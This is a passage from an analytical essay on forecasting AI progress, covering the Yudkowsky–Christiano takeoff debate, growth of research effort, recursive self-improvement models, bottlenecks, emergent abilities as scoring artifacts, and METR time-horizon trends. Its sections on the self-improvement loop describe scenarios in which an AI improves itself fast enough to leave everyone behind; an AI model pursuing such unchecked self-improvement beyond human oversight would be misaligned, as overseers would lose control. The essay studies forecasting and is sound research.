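Byrnes's brain-like method would not follow this pattern, because he expects it to look useless until its developers solve the hard part. If it needs only a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022, as he guesses, and leading models' computation has since grown by 4.1× a year, it would now need nearly 300,000 times less computation than they do. That equals about nine years of growth, roughly three times as many as the Transformer was worth in 2017. The gap would widen every year that nobody found the method and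 developers kept scaling up the old one.

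## Does sustained effort keep progress smooth?

A much better method can stay hidden for years only if hardly anyone is looking in the right place. People who expect continuous progress doubt that this happens in AI, because so many people are now looking. They argue that where many capable people have long earned money by improving something, the large, easy gains have already been found, and the remaining gains are small or take a lot of work.

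Suppose each researcher in a field has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of finding a certain idea worth ten years of ordinary progress. If ten people work there for ten years, the chance that they all miss it is about 90%. With a thousand people, it is about 1 in 20,000. Progress in the small field can still jump when a serious team arrives, so if sustained effort keeps progress smooth, jumps should happen mainly where effort is new.

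If the idea is harder to find, and each researcher's chance is one in a million, the thousand people will miss it 99 times out of 100. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so a crowded field is weak evidence against a large idea that is very hard to find. A simple core of general intelligence might be such an idea. If a half-finished version earns nothing, as Byrnes expects, few people will work on it, and the thousands who improve language models hardly count as effort on the core.

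New easy gains can also appear when cheaper chips and stronger models make old ideas workable. For example, reinforcement learning could improve language models' reasoning once the models were good enough. Progress can therefore still speed up in a crowded field, though several teams are likely to notice the same opportunity.

### Go and chess

Little effort went into computer Go until DeepMind entered the field, and Christiano accepted that AlphaGo's self-taught successor, AlphaGo Zero, came about ten years ahead of the trend. A lead of that size is a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. (In the 2021 debate, people mostly called the system AlphaZero, the name of a later version that also plays chess.)

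Christiano's first estimate was smaller. Go players measure differences in skill by the number of stones a weaker player needs as a head start to make the game even. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's own figures, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was barely ahead of that trend. AlphaGo Zero added about eight stones, which put it seven to ten years ahead. Christiano attributed about three of those years to extra computation and settled on a lead of five or six.

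Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched the past for a metric that made the jump in Go look predictable. He said Elo was the obvious metric, and asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed 230 Elo points. He then redid the calculation in Elo and found that AlphaGo Zero was 11 years early, before he adjusted for hardware and inflated ratings.

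The change of scale therefore raised the raw figure only from between seven and ten years to 11. Yudkowsky's objection still holds in general, because a scale that squeezes the strongest players together can hide a jump at the top. Elo ratings are also hard to verify across large gaps. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 3,200 points over the programs of 2012 therefore means odds of 100 million to one, which nobody can check by playing. The lead is instead calculated through a chain of intermediate programs, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gaps.

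Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new compared with the AI of its day. Both can be right, because in 2015 many people were working on neural networks and few on Go. The lack of effort on Go itself left room for a jump when DeepMind applied neural networks to it.

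Yudkowsky did not foresee AlphaGo, and wrote that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to playing far above any human, and he stressed that this did not require any program to improve itself.

Chess is the natural comparison with Go, because people had worked on computer chess steadily for decades. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the graph of chess ratings to look like. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion, but guessed that the slope would steepen around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, then jump with DeepMind's programs. The ratings in fact rose without any jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by the same method, but its lead over existing programs was far smaller in chess.

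The effort claim predicts this difference, but other facts about the two games would also lead us to expect it. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but nothing so simple works in Go, so a network that judges positions could add much more there. Yudkowsky also noted that chess was no longer interesting by then, and that DeepMind wanted simpler code that could do more things. The difference supports Christiano, but it comes from a single comparison.

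### A crowd that has only just arrived

Many people now work on AI, but most of them started recently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses estimates that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and that the leading laboratories together have grown at a similar rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the growth at two to three times a year for 2023 to 2025. Over the same period, the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Spending is harder to track because the companies don't publish what they spend on research. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for much of the work.

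If staff grows 2.3-fold every year, 57% of all the years of work ever put into the field fall within the last twelve months. For chips the figure is 70%. The claim that sustained effort keeps progress smooth requires many people working for a long time, and a field growing this fast has had many people only briefly. Chess programmers had decades to find the easy gains. AI research is also decades old, but most of the effort has come since ChatGPT, and much of it has gone into systems that didn't exist five years ago.

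Effort also has to keep growing to have the same effect. The best-known evidence is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year for four decades. Moore's law is one of the smoothest trends in technology, and the industry kept it smooth by hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that the same research effort also produces less progress over time in farming and medicine.

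Economists often summarise the returns to effort as the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total effort ever spent on it doubles. I will call this number *r*. One estimate of *r* for chess programs is 0.83, so doubling the total effort makes them about 1.8 times as efficient.

Suppose *r* is 1 for AI and the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold a year. Cumulative research effort, and so efficiency, doubles every ten months. If the companies stopped hiring, the next doubling would take 14 months, the one after that 29, and the next 58. Progress would slow gradually, but forecasts that extended the old trend would soon be badly wrong. By the same arithmetic, progress would speed up if effort suddenly grew faster, which AI may soon make possible.

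### When AI supplies the effort

The chip industry took four decades to multiply its researchers by 18. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a company with an artificial researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computation from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. Without extra spending, the same increase would take a little over a year, if the useful work a given budget buys keeps growing about tenfold annually. OpenAI has already begun to shift computation this way. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been under 1% at the start, but few companies have ever increased any research input that fast.

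Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used *k*, the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, to describe how AI might improve itself. For AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement lets the AI find. As with the neutrons in Fermi's pile, one improvement by a person leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total when *k* is below 1, and the total has no limit once *k* reaches 1.

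Yudkowsky imagined three outcomes. If *k* stays well below 1, the process dies out, and millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one of them would. If *k* is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, growth speeds up gradually while AI takes over more of the work. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, it leaves everyone else behind.

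Speed depends on the delay between rounds as well as on *k*. Fermi's pile doubled its activity every two minutes, because it needed the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases late. Counting only the neutrons that come out at once, its *k* was 0.9946. If those alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time between making an improvement and using it to find the next one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if *k* is 2 and each round takes six months because developers must train a new model, the pace of improvement doubles every six months, which is very fast but still an ordinary exponential trend.

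Christiano made a similar point to Soares in 2022. He thought even very weak systems could have a *k* above 1, so it was useful to ask how long a system takes to make a given improvement. In his model, AI's contribution to AI research starts small and grows steadily, and the takeoff begins when it overtakes the human contribution.

Suppose people alone make one unit of progress a year, AI begins by adding an eighth as much, and its contribution doubles with every unit of progress. The first seven units take 10.7, 9.6, 8, 6, 4, 2.4 and 1.3 months. AI matches the human contribution after a little over two years. If nothing else slowed progress, all the rest would fit into about 15 more months. This series has no jumps, but any institution would find it hard to keep up with the last part.

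AI and people may also work better together than either would alone. Christiano thinks so, and Ngo argued in 2021 that people will do whatever AI can't yet do, which should make any threshold less sharp. Yudkowsky expects an AI to be much less useful while its abilities are incomplete, and then to become able to carry on without people.

Their disagreement is about how fast *k* rises. In the feedback model, a fraction *k* of all progress comes from follow-on improvements. If *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over four years, AI's share of progress grows from half to nine-tenths, and anyone measuring it will see *k* approaching 1. If one discovery raises *k* from 0.2 to 1.2, AI accounts for only a fifth of progress the day before. Christiano expects a steady rise because AI should learn to do research at about the same time as it learns other skilled work. He predicted in 2022 that when AI doubles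 the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year elsewhere, and more likely about a trillion.

Soares replied that self-improvement was no longer central to his view. He thought AI might first cross whatever threshold separated humans from chimpanzees, and would then pull ahead even if it did little to improve itself. A smooth rise in *k* would not reassure someone who expects this.

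### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is the best attempt so far to measure the loop. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. At that rate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

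In the feedback model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6. With steady growth in people and chips, AI's help would eventually speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues think *k* has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows. Epoch AI has guessed that software of all kinds improves tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. If research effort grew tenfold instead, the threshold rises to about 32%. The reported productivity gains are also uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold for one of its models.

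These estimates also leave out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this skill in AI systems and human experts, using small tasks that each run on a single chip. The amount of computation that good choices are worth has lately doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index, or about 15% per point. If the same rate applies at the companies' scale, algorithmic progress sustains itself whenever a measure of the return to better researchers exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 0.15 to 0.3 for a closely related quantity. But a company's experiments are much larger, noisier and slower than these tasks, so the result could easily fail to carry over.

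Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates efficiency from capability, which most models combine. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computation for each. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

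Here *r* becomes important. If AI did nearly all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency would double the number of AI researchers those chips could run. With an *r* above 1, progress would speed up. With an *r* below 1, it would slow down even though every researcher was a machine. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because the efficiency of AI has grown slightly faster than the staff working on it. Published estimates, which Tadepalli collects, are spread on both sides of 1:

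| What researchers measured | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, another estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a range of 1 to 4 across several kinds of software.

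An *r* just above 1 implies gradual acceleration, not a sudden explosion. In Tadepalli's model, when AI does nearly everything, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*r* − 1) each time total research doubles. If *r* is 1.07, the growth rate rises by 5% per doubling, so progress would be only about 60% faster after ten doublings. If *r* is 1.89, it rises by 85% per doubling, and if *r* is 0.83, it falls by 11%. This range matters more than whether the central estimate is slightly above or below 1.

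For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above what the loop needs. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

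Loops that include hardware are slower but more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop sustains itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips, each taken alone. These are judgments, so the software figure's agreement with Tadepalli's 49% means little. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to unlimited growth within six years. The claim that such growth would start suddenly is much stronger, and six years would give people a lot of time to notice.

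### What could slow the loop

The clearest measurements of a bottleneck come from ordinary software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools, and compared each with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 180% more changes to their projects, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. More new apps appeared on several of the four app marketplaces the paper studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise on any of them.

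Once code is written, somebody still has to review it, decide whether it's worth releasing, and persuade people to use it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means it hardly can. They can't observe software that companies build for their own use, which includes nearly all the software built inside an AI company.

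Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each engineer added to its software per day rose roughly eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. If the pattern on GitHub applies there, the gain in research is much smaller. That pattern may apply less to AI research, because a program can measure whether a new training method reduces loss, and nobody has to persuade customers to download the method.

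A bottleneck can also loosen as AI learns to do the tasks that still need people. In Tadepalli's model, if AI does a share *a* of the tasks in unlimited quantity, the same people can produce at most (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as much, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At a σ of 0.25, AI doing half the tasks raises the limit to 2.5 times the old output, and AI doing 90% raises it to 22 times. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370 times. The limit therefore depends heavily on the share of tasks that people still do. Anthropic has sorted its research on AI models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals.

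Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if thinking and experiments can't replace each other. More AI researchers would then produce more ideas but have to wait for the same chips to test them, so the acceleration would die out. Companies' past choices have been used to estimate how well thinking can replace experiments, but the result was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Experiments are a large part of the work. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. Better research taste would help, because researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck because it counts only the computation that runs AI researchers.

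Cunningham and colleagues also expect that AI will improve some parts of training much more than others, which could cause a temporary spurt. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from one process and half from another, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. *k* could rise above 1 while AI improves the parts it is good at, then fall back once the remaining parts make up most of the cost. Efficiency would rise steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old growth rate, so extrapolating from the steep period would wrongly predict an explosion.

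## When does a trend in a metric show real continuity?

A forecaster who extrapolates from a temporary spurt will be wrong even if every measurement is accurate. The choice of metric can also cause mistakes, because a metric can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily, or change smoothly while an ability appears very quickly.

### Scoring that creates a jump

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and an AI gets credit only if all 30 are right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve about 4% of such problems (0.9³⁰). At 95% it will solve 21%, and at 99% it will solve 74%. The average number of wrong steps per problem falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.3.

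The size of the test also matters. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about one 30-step problem in 800. On a test with 200 such problems, it will score zero 78% of the time, and weaker AIs will score zero even more often. The scores will look flat and then jump, even if the AI was improving all along.

In 2022 many researchers thought that language models were making real leaps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted models' scores against the computation used to train them. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion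 did much better. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counted 137 such abilities listed by Wei and colleagues.

A flat line can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM kept much the same design, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance. Size was not the only factor, since PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, although both were more than twice as large.

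In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability to the scoring. They assumed that the probability *p* of getting one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right rises smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting *L* tokens right in a row is then about *p*^*L*, the same calculation as for the 30 steps.

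"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only perfect answers got credit, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model sizes. When the same answers were scored by how many digits someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the improvement was gradual. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than chance would predict.

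"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed sudden gains, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may partly reflect how many tests use those two metrics. The paper's experiment with extra test questions is much better evidence, because it kept the original strict scoring and confirmed a prediction that others had not checked.

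### Which sudden gains remain

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict scoring can disguise gradual progress. But they pointed out that scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long string of correct tokens. They had also measured models' losses on six of the tests and found that they improved while the scores stayed flat. This did not help them predict the model size at which the scores would jump.

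In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematics word problems in both languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. (This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's losses, which were measured on different text.) For the exam questions, the threshold was the same with metrics that give partial credit.

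One of those metrics, the Brier score, had made LaMDA's leaps disappear in the 2023 study. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In Du and colleagues' experiment it also fell before the threshold, but they did not count this as progress. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence will average 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% will score 0.75, even though neither has any information about the answer. A smooth improvement in the score can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident rather than more able.

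*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) also found that a gradual metric isn't enough, because a larger model can raise the probability of wrong answers too. Suppose it raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model now picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. On one set of science questions, the probability of the right answer tracked training computation closely for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the other options, the result tracked computation closely for only about 40%.

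Chance can also make a metric jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had practised with. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting points, yet at many sizes they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even on a metric that gives partial credit. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their charts will jump when a run lands in the successful group. But the gradual rise began only above a minimum size, below which no network learned the skill.

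Some jumps happen within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model went from giving the right token almost no probability to giving it a high one within about one saved copy. The jump came at a different point in each run, but earlier on average in larger models. The researchers took attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, from the saved copy after the jump and inserted them into the one before it. Patterns from just 16 of the network's attention units recovered most of the new ability.

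These jumps are real, but they occurred in narrow skills and very small models. They would probably be short if measured in years, because somewhat larger models learned the same skills reliably.

At the start of 2026, researchers disagreed about how unpredictable such gains were, and could not yet tell whether new methods would help predict them from smaller models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In November, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that does help. Small models score near zero on hard tests, so there is no trend to extend. The team made the tests easier by showing models part of a worked solution, for example with half the words hidden. Scores then rose smoothly with the size of both the hint and the model, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. The team could therefore fit one formula to the small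 models' scores with hints and use it to forecast a large model's score with no hint.

The Delphi models were trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computation. Without hints, those trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most about 2% on a set of mathematics word problems. In the most accurate version of the method with hints, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, this version forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times more to within three points of the actual 25.9%. Extending the trend in scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, using hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

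Random variation between runs mattered here too. Forecasts for Delphi were off by 10.2 points on average when they used a single run for most model sizes, and by 3.3 points when they used several. The method also needs a test with worked solutions, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families built for this kind of comparison. Still, the results suggest that much of the apparent unpredictability came from tests too hard to show progress in small models.

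### Totals that hide a jump

A smooth curve can also be the sum of many sudden gains. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network learns in separate pieces, which they call quanta. The network either has each piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the *k*th piece is useful for a share of the text proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)), then after *n* pieces the loss that remains to be removed is roughly proportional to *n*^(−α), which is the smooth power law that researchers see.

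For example, if α is 1, a network that has learned 100 pieces will cut the remaining loss by only about 1% when it learns the next one. The new ability might go from absent to present in a day, but nobody would notice it on a chart of total loss.

The researchers first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros included an odd number of ones. It learned each subtask suddenly, at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

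"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tracked predictions of individual tokens across Pythia language models of different sizes. A few predictions improved at one size, but most improved at several. The paper suggests that most tokens depend on many quanta, the discrete skills it assumes models learn. That may be true, but the same explanation could fit almost any gradual curve, so the quantization model needed better evidence.

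*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training, and then stayed flat again. These falls had similar shapes, and counting how many tokens were falling at each point reproduced the smooth curve of total loss. When the researchers gave more weight to text whose tokens were about to become learnable, loss fell 11% faster. Their method fits an S-shaped curve to every token, which biases it towards finding a single fall, but the faster training suggests that the timing they measured is real.

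The timing was also similar across three separate runs, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appear at random times. The results may differ because the models in this experiment were larger, or because predicting one token in one sentence is much less to learn than a skill.

The loss on a single example can also hide several gains. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses fell at the same time. The groups showed when the model learned each digit position. To find when it learned to carry a digit, they had to split each example's loss according to the directions in which the network's parameters were moving.

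The idea of separate pieces, or quanta, still has problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only afterwards, that quanta often don't match any recognisable skill, and that the model ignores how skills build on each other. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), loss usually falls faster during training than the model predicts. So there is good evidence for many small sudden gains, but weaker evidence for this account of them.

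A skill is weighted in the average loss by how often the text requires it. If one token in a million depends on a model's ability to find security holes, and mastering that skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by five millionths. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's measure was about 16,000 times larger. This is one reason average loss gives so little warning of particular abilities.

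World output similarly hides jumps because it weights each product by what people pay for it. If an industry accounts for 1% of the economy and triples its production in a year, it adds only about two percentage points to growth. If the price then falls by two-thirds, people spend no more on its products than before, and the next tripling adds no more than the first. Astral Codex Ten shows a chart of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to spot, although some trades changed completely. Smooth growth in world output is therefore weak evidence that no technology jumped. It is better evidence that most of the economy rarely jumps at once, as it might if an AI could do nearly every job.

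### Metrics chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky objects to many smooth histories on the grounds that someone can always find a smooth metric after a jump. In a sense this is mathematically true. Suppose scores in four successive years are 1, 2, 60 and 61. A new metric that equals 1, 2, 3 and 4 at those scores makes progress a straight line. This is why Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether to measure Go programs in stones or Elo points.

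A trend in a new metric is useful only if it predicts something its inventor hasn't seen. Fermi's ratio did, because his team used it to predict which layer would be critical before they built it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo chose to count wrong digits after others had reported the jumps, but their explanation also predicted what would happen with more test questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues avoided the objection to choosing a metric afterward by forecasting the ordinary score for models that hadn't been used to fit the formula.

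The objection is strongest against historians, who can try many metrics and keep the smoothest, and much weaker against a forecaster who publishes a prediction of a metric's next value. But people may find even a correct metric too late for it to help, as they would with the imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year.

### When a system becomes worth using

Users can see a jump even when the best metric shows none. Suppose the 30-step task takes a person an hour by hand, and checking an AI's answer takes 20 minutes. If the answer is wrong, the person does the whole task by hand. Using the AI takes about 62 minutes on average if it gets each step right 96% of the time, and about 56 minutes if it gets each step right 97% of the time. A sensible person will therefore use the second system but not the first, although their accuracy per step is almost the same.

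If everyone had the same task, everyone would start using AI at once. In practice, people's thresholds for using it differ. A programmer whose tests check an answer in a second will start much earlier than a lawyer who has to read every page. So use will spread more gradually, unless many tasks have similar thresholds.

A method may also help only models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematics problems only at about 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, though other researchers soon made it work at 11 billion with a different kind of model. If developers adopt such a method as soon as it helps, the trend will change even if the underlying models are improving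 at the same rate.

A metric can fail to show a sudden improvement if researchers keep testing models in the old way. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A chart of only their direct answers would have understated what they could do.

### When to extend a trend

It is reasonable to extend a trend if these conditions hold:

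- The forecaster chose the metric and the shape of the curve in advance. The shape matters as much as the metric, since the Great Eastern was about 400 years early on one curve and 11 or 13 on another.
- The inputs are still growing as before. Suppose a score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the score will rise about 6 points a year, and if growth slows to twofold, it will rise only 3.
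- The score is not near its ceiling. If the odds of a right answer multiply by 2.7 every year, a score of 50% becomes 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. Progress seems to stall only because few questions are left. The same problem occurs near zero, where a score might go from 0.7% to 1.8% to 4.7% before it seems to take off.
- People are already working to improve the thing that the metric measures. Astral Codex Ten imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to create a sales department. Its sales would stay near zero for years and then leap when somebody noticed. Similarly, a flat trend in an ability that developers have ignored is little evidence about what will happen when they try.
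- No new feedback is speeding up the work. Astral Codex Ten recounts a partly imagined argument in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects Moore's law to keep its old pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asks why engineers who think a million times faster would still need a year and a half for each doubling. At the same rate of progress per thought they would need about 47 seconds, though experiments and factories would slow them down.

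For AI, the condition about feedback is now the most doubtful, because AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them. A forecaster can extend a trend by one doubling without assuming much about feedback, but a forecast of ten doublings depends heavily on how strong the feedback becomes.

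## How well have AI trends been extrapolated so far?

Most forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 by extrapolating AI trends were too low. How far too low depends heavily on the metric, and sometimes on which past period the forecaster extrapolated from.

### Time horizons

METR publishes the trend that forecasters quote most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating an AI by its *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a skilled person takes, so an AI with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in one hour. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had each AI try the same ones.

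METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating an AI's chance of success to the length of the task. Suppose an AI's odds of finishing a one-hour task are 4 to 1 (80%), and the odds halve whenever the length doubles. The odds are 2 to 1 at two hours and even at four, so its 50% horizon is four hours. For an employer who needs 80% reliability, the horizon is only one hour.

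In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by 20 months gives a little over seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long, doubling about every 3.6 months. The old trend would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, 13 months after AI did.

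Kwa and colleagues had noticed that the trend since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling about every four months. Extending that rate gives 32 hours, which is quite close. The two forecasts use the same metric and data and differ only in how much of the past the forecaster thought relevant.

METR also changed the tasks. In January, METR (2026) removed flawed tasks and added longer ones, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the rest. In November it added tasks that it expects to take people much longer still. The one-hour result from March 2025 and the 27-hour result from November 2026 therefore come from different tests, which could explain part of the gap between forecast and result.

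Single measurements are very rough too. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. A trend through many models is less uncertain than any one measurement, but a forecaster can't tell whether a single release is ahead of schedule.

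Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, when the old trend implied less than 20. Within weeks a model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. November's 27 hours is only slightly above the forecast. The tasks had become harder in the meantime, so the original forecast may still have been too low, but Cotra may also have overreacted to one noisy result.

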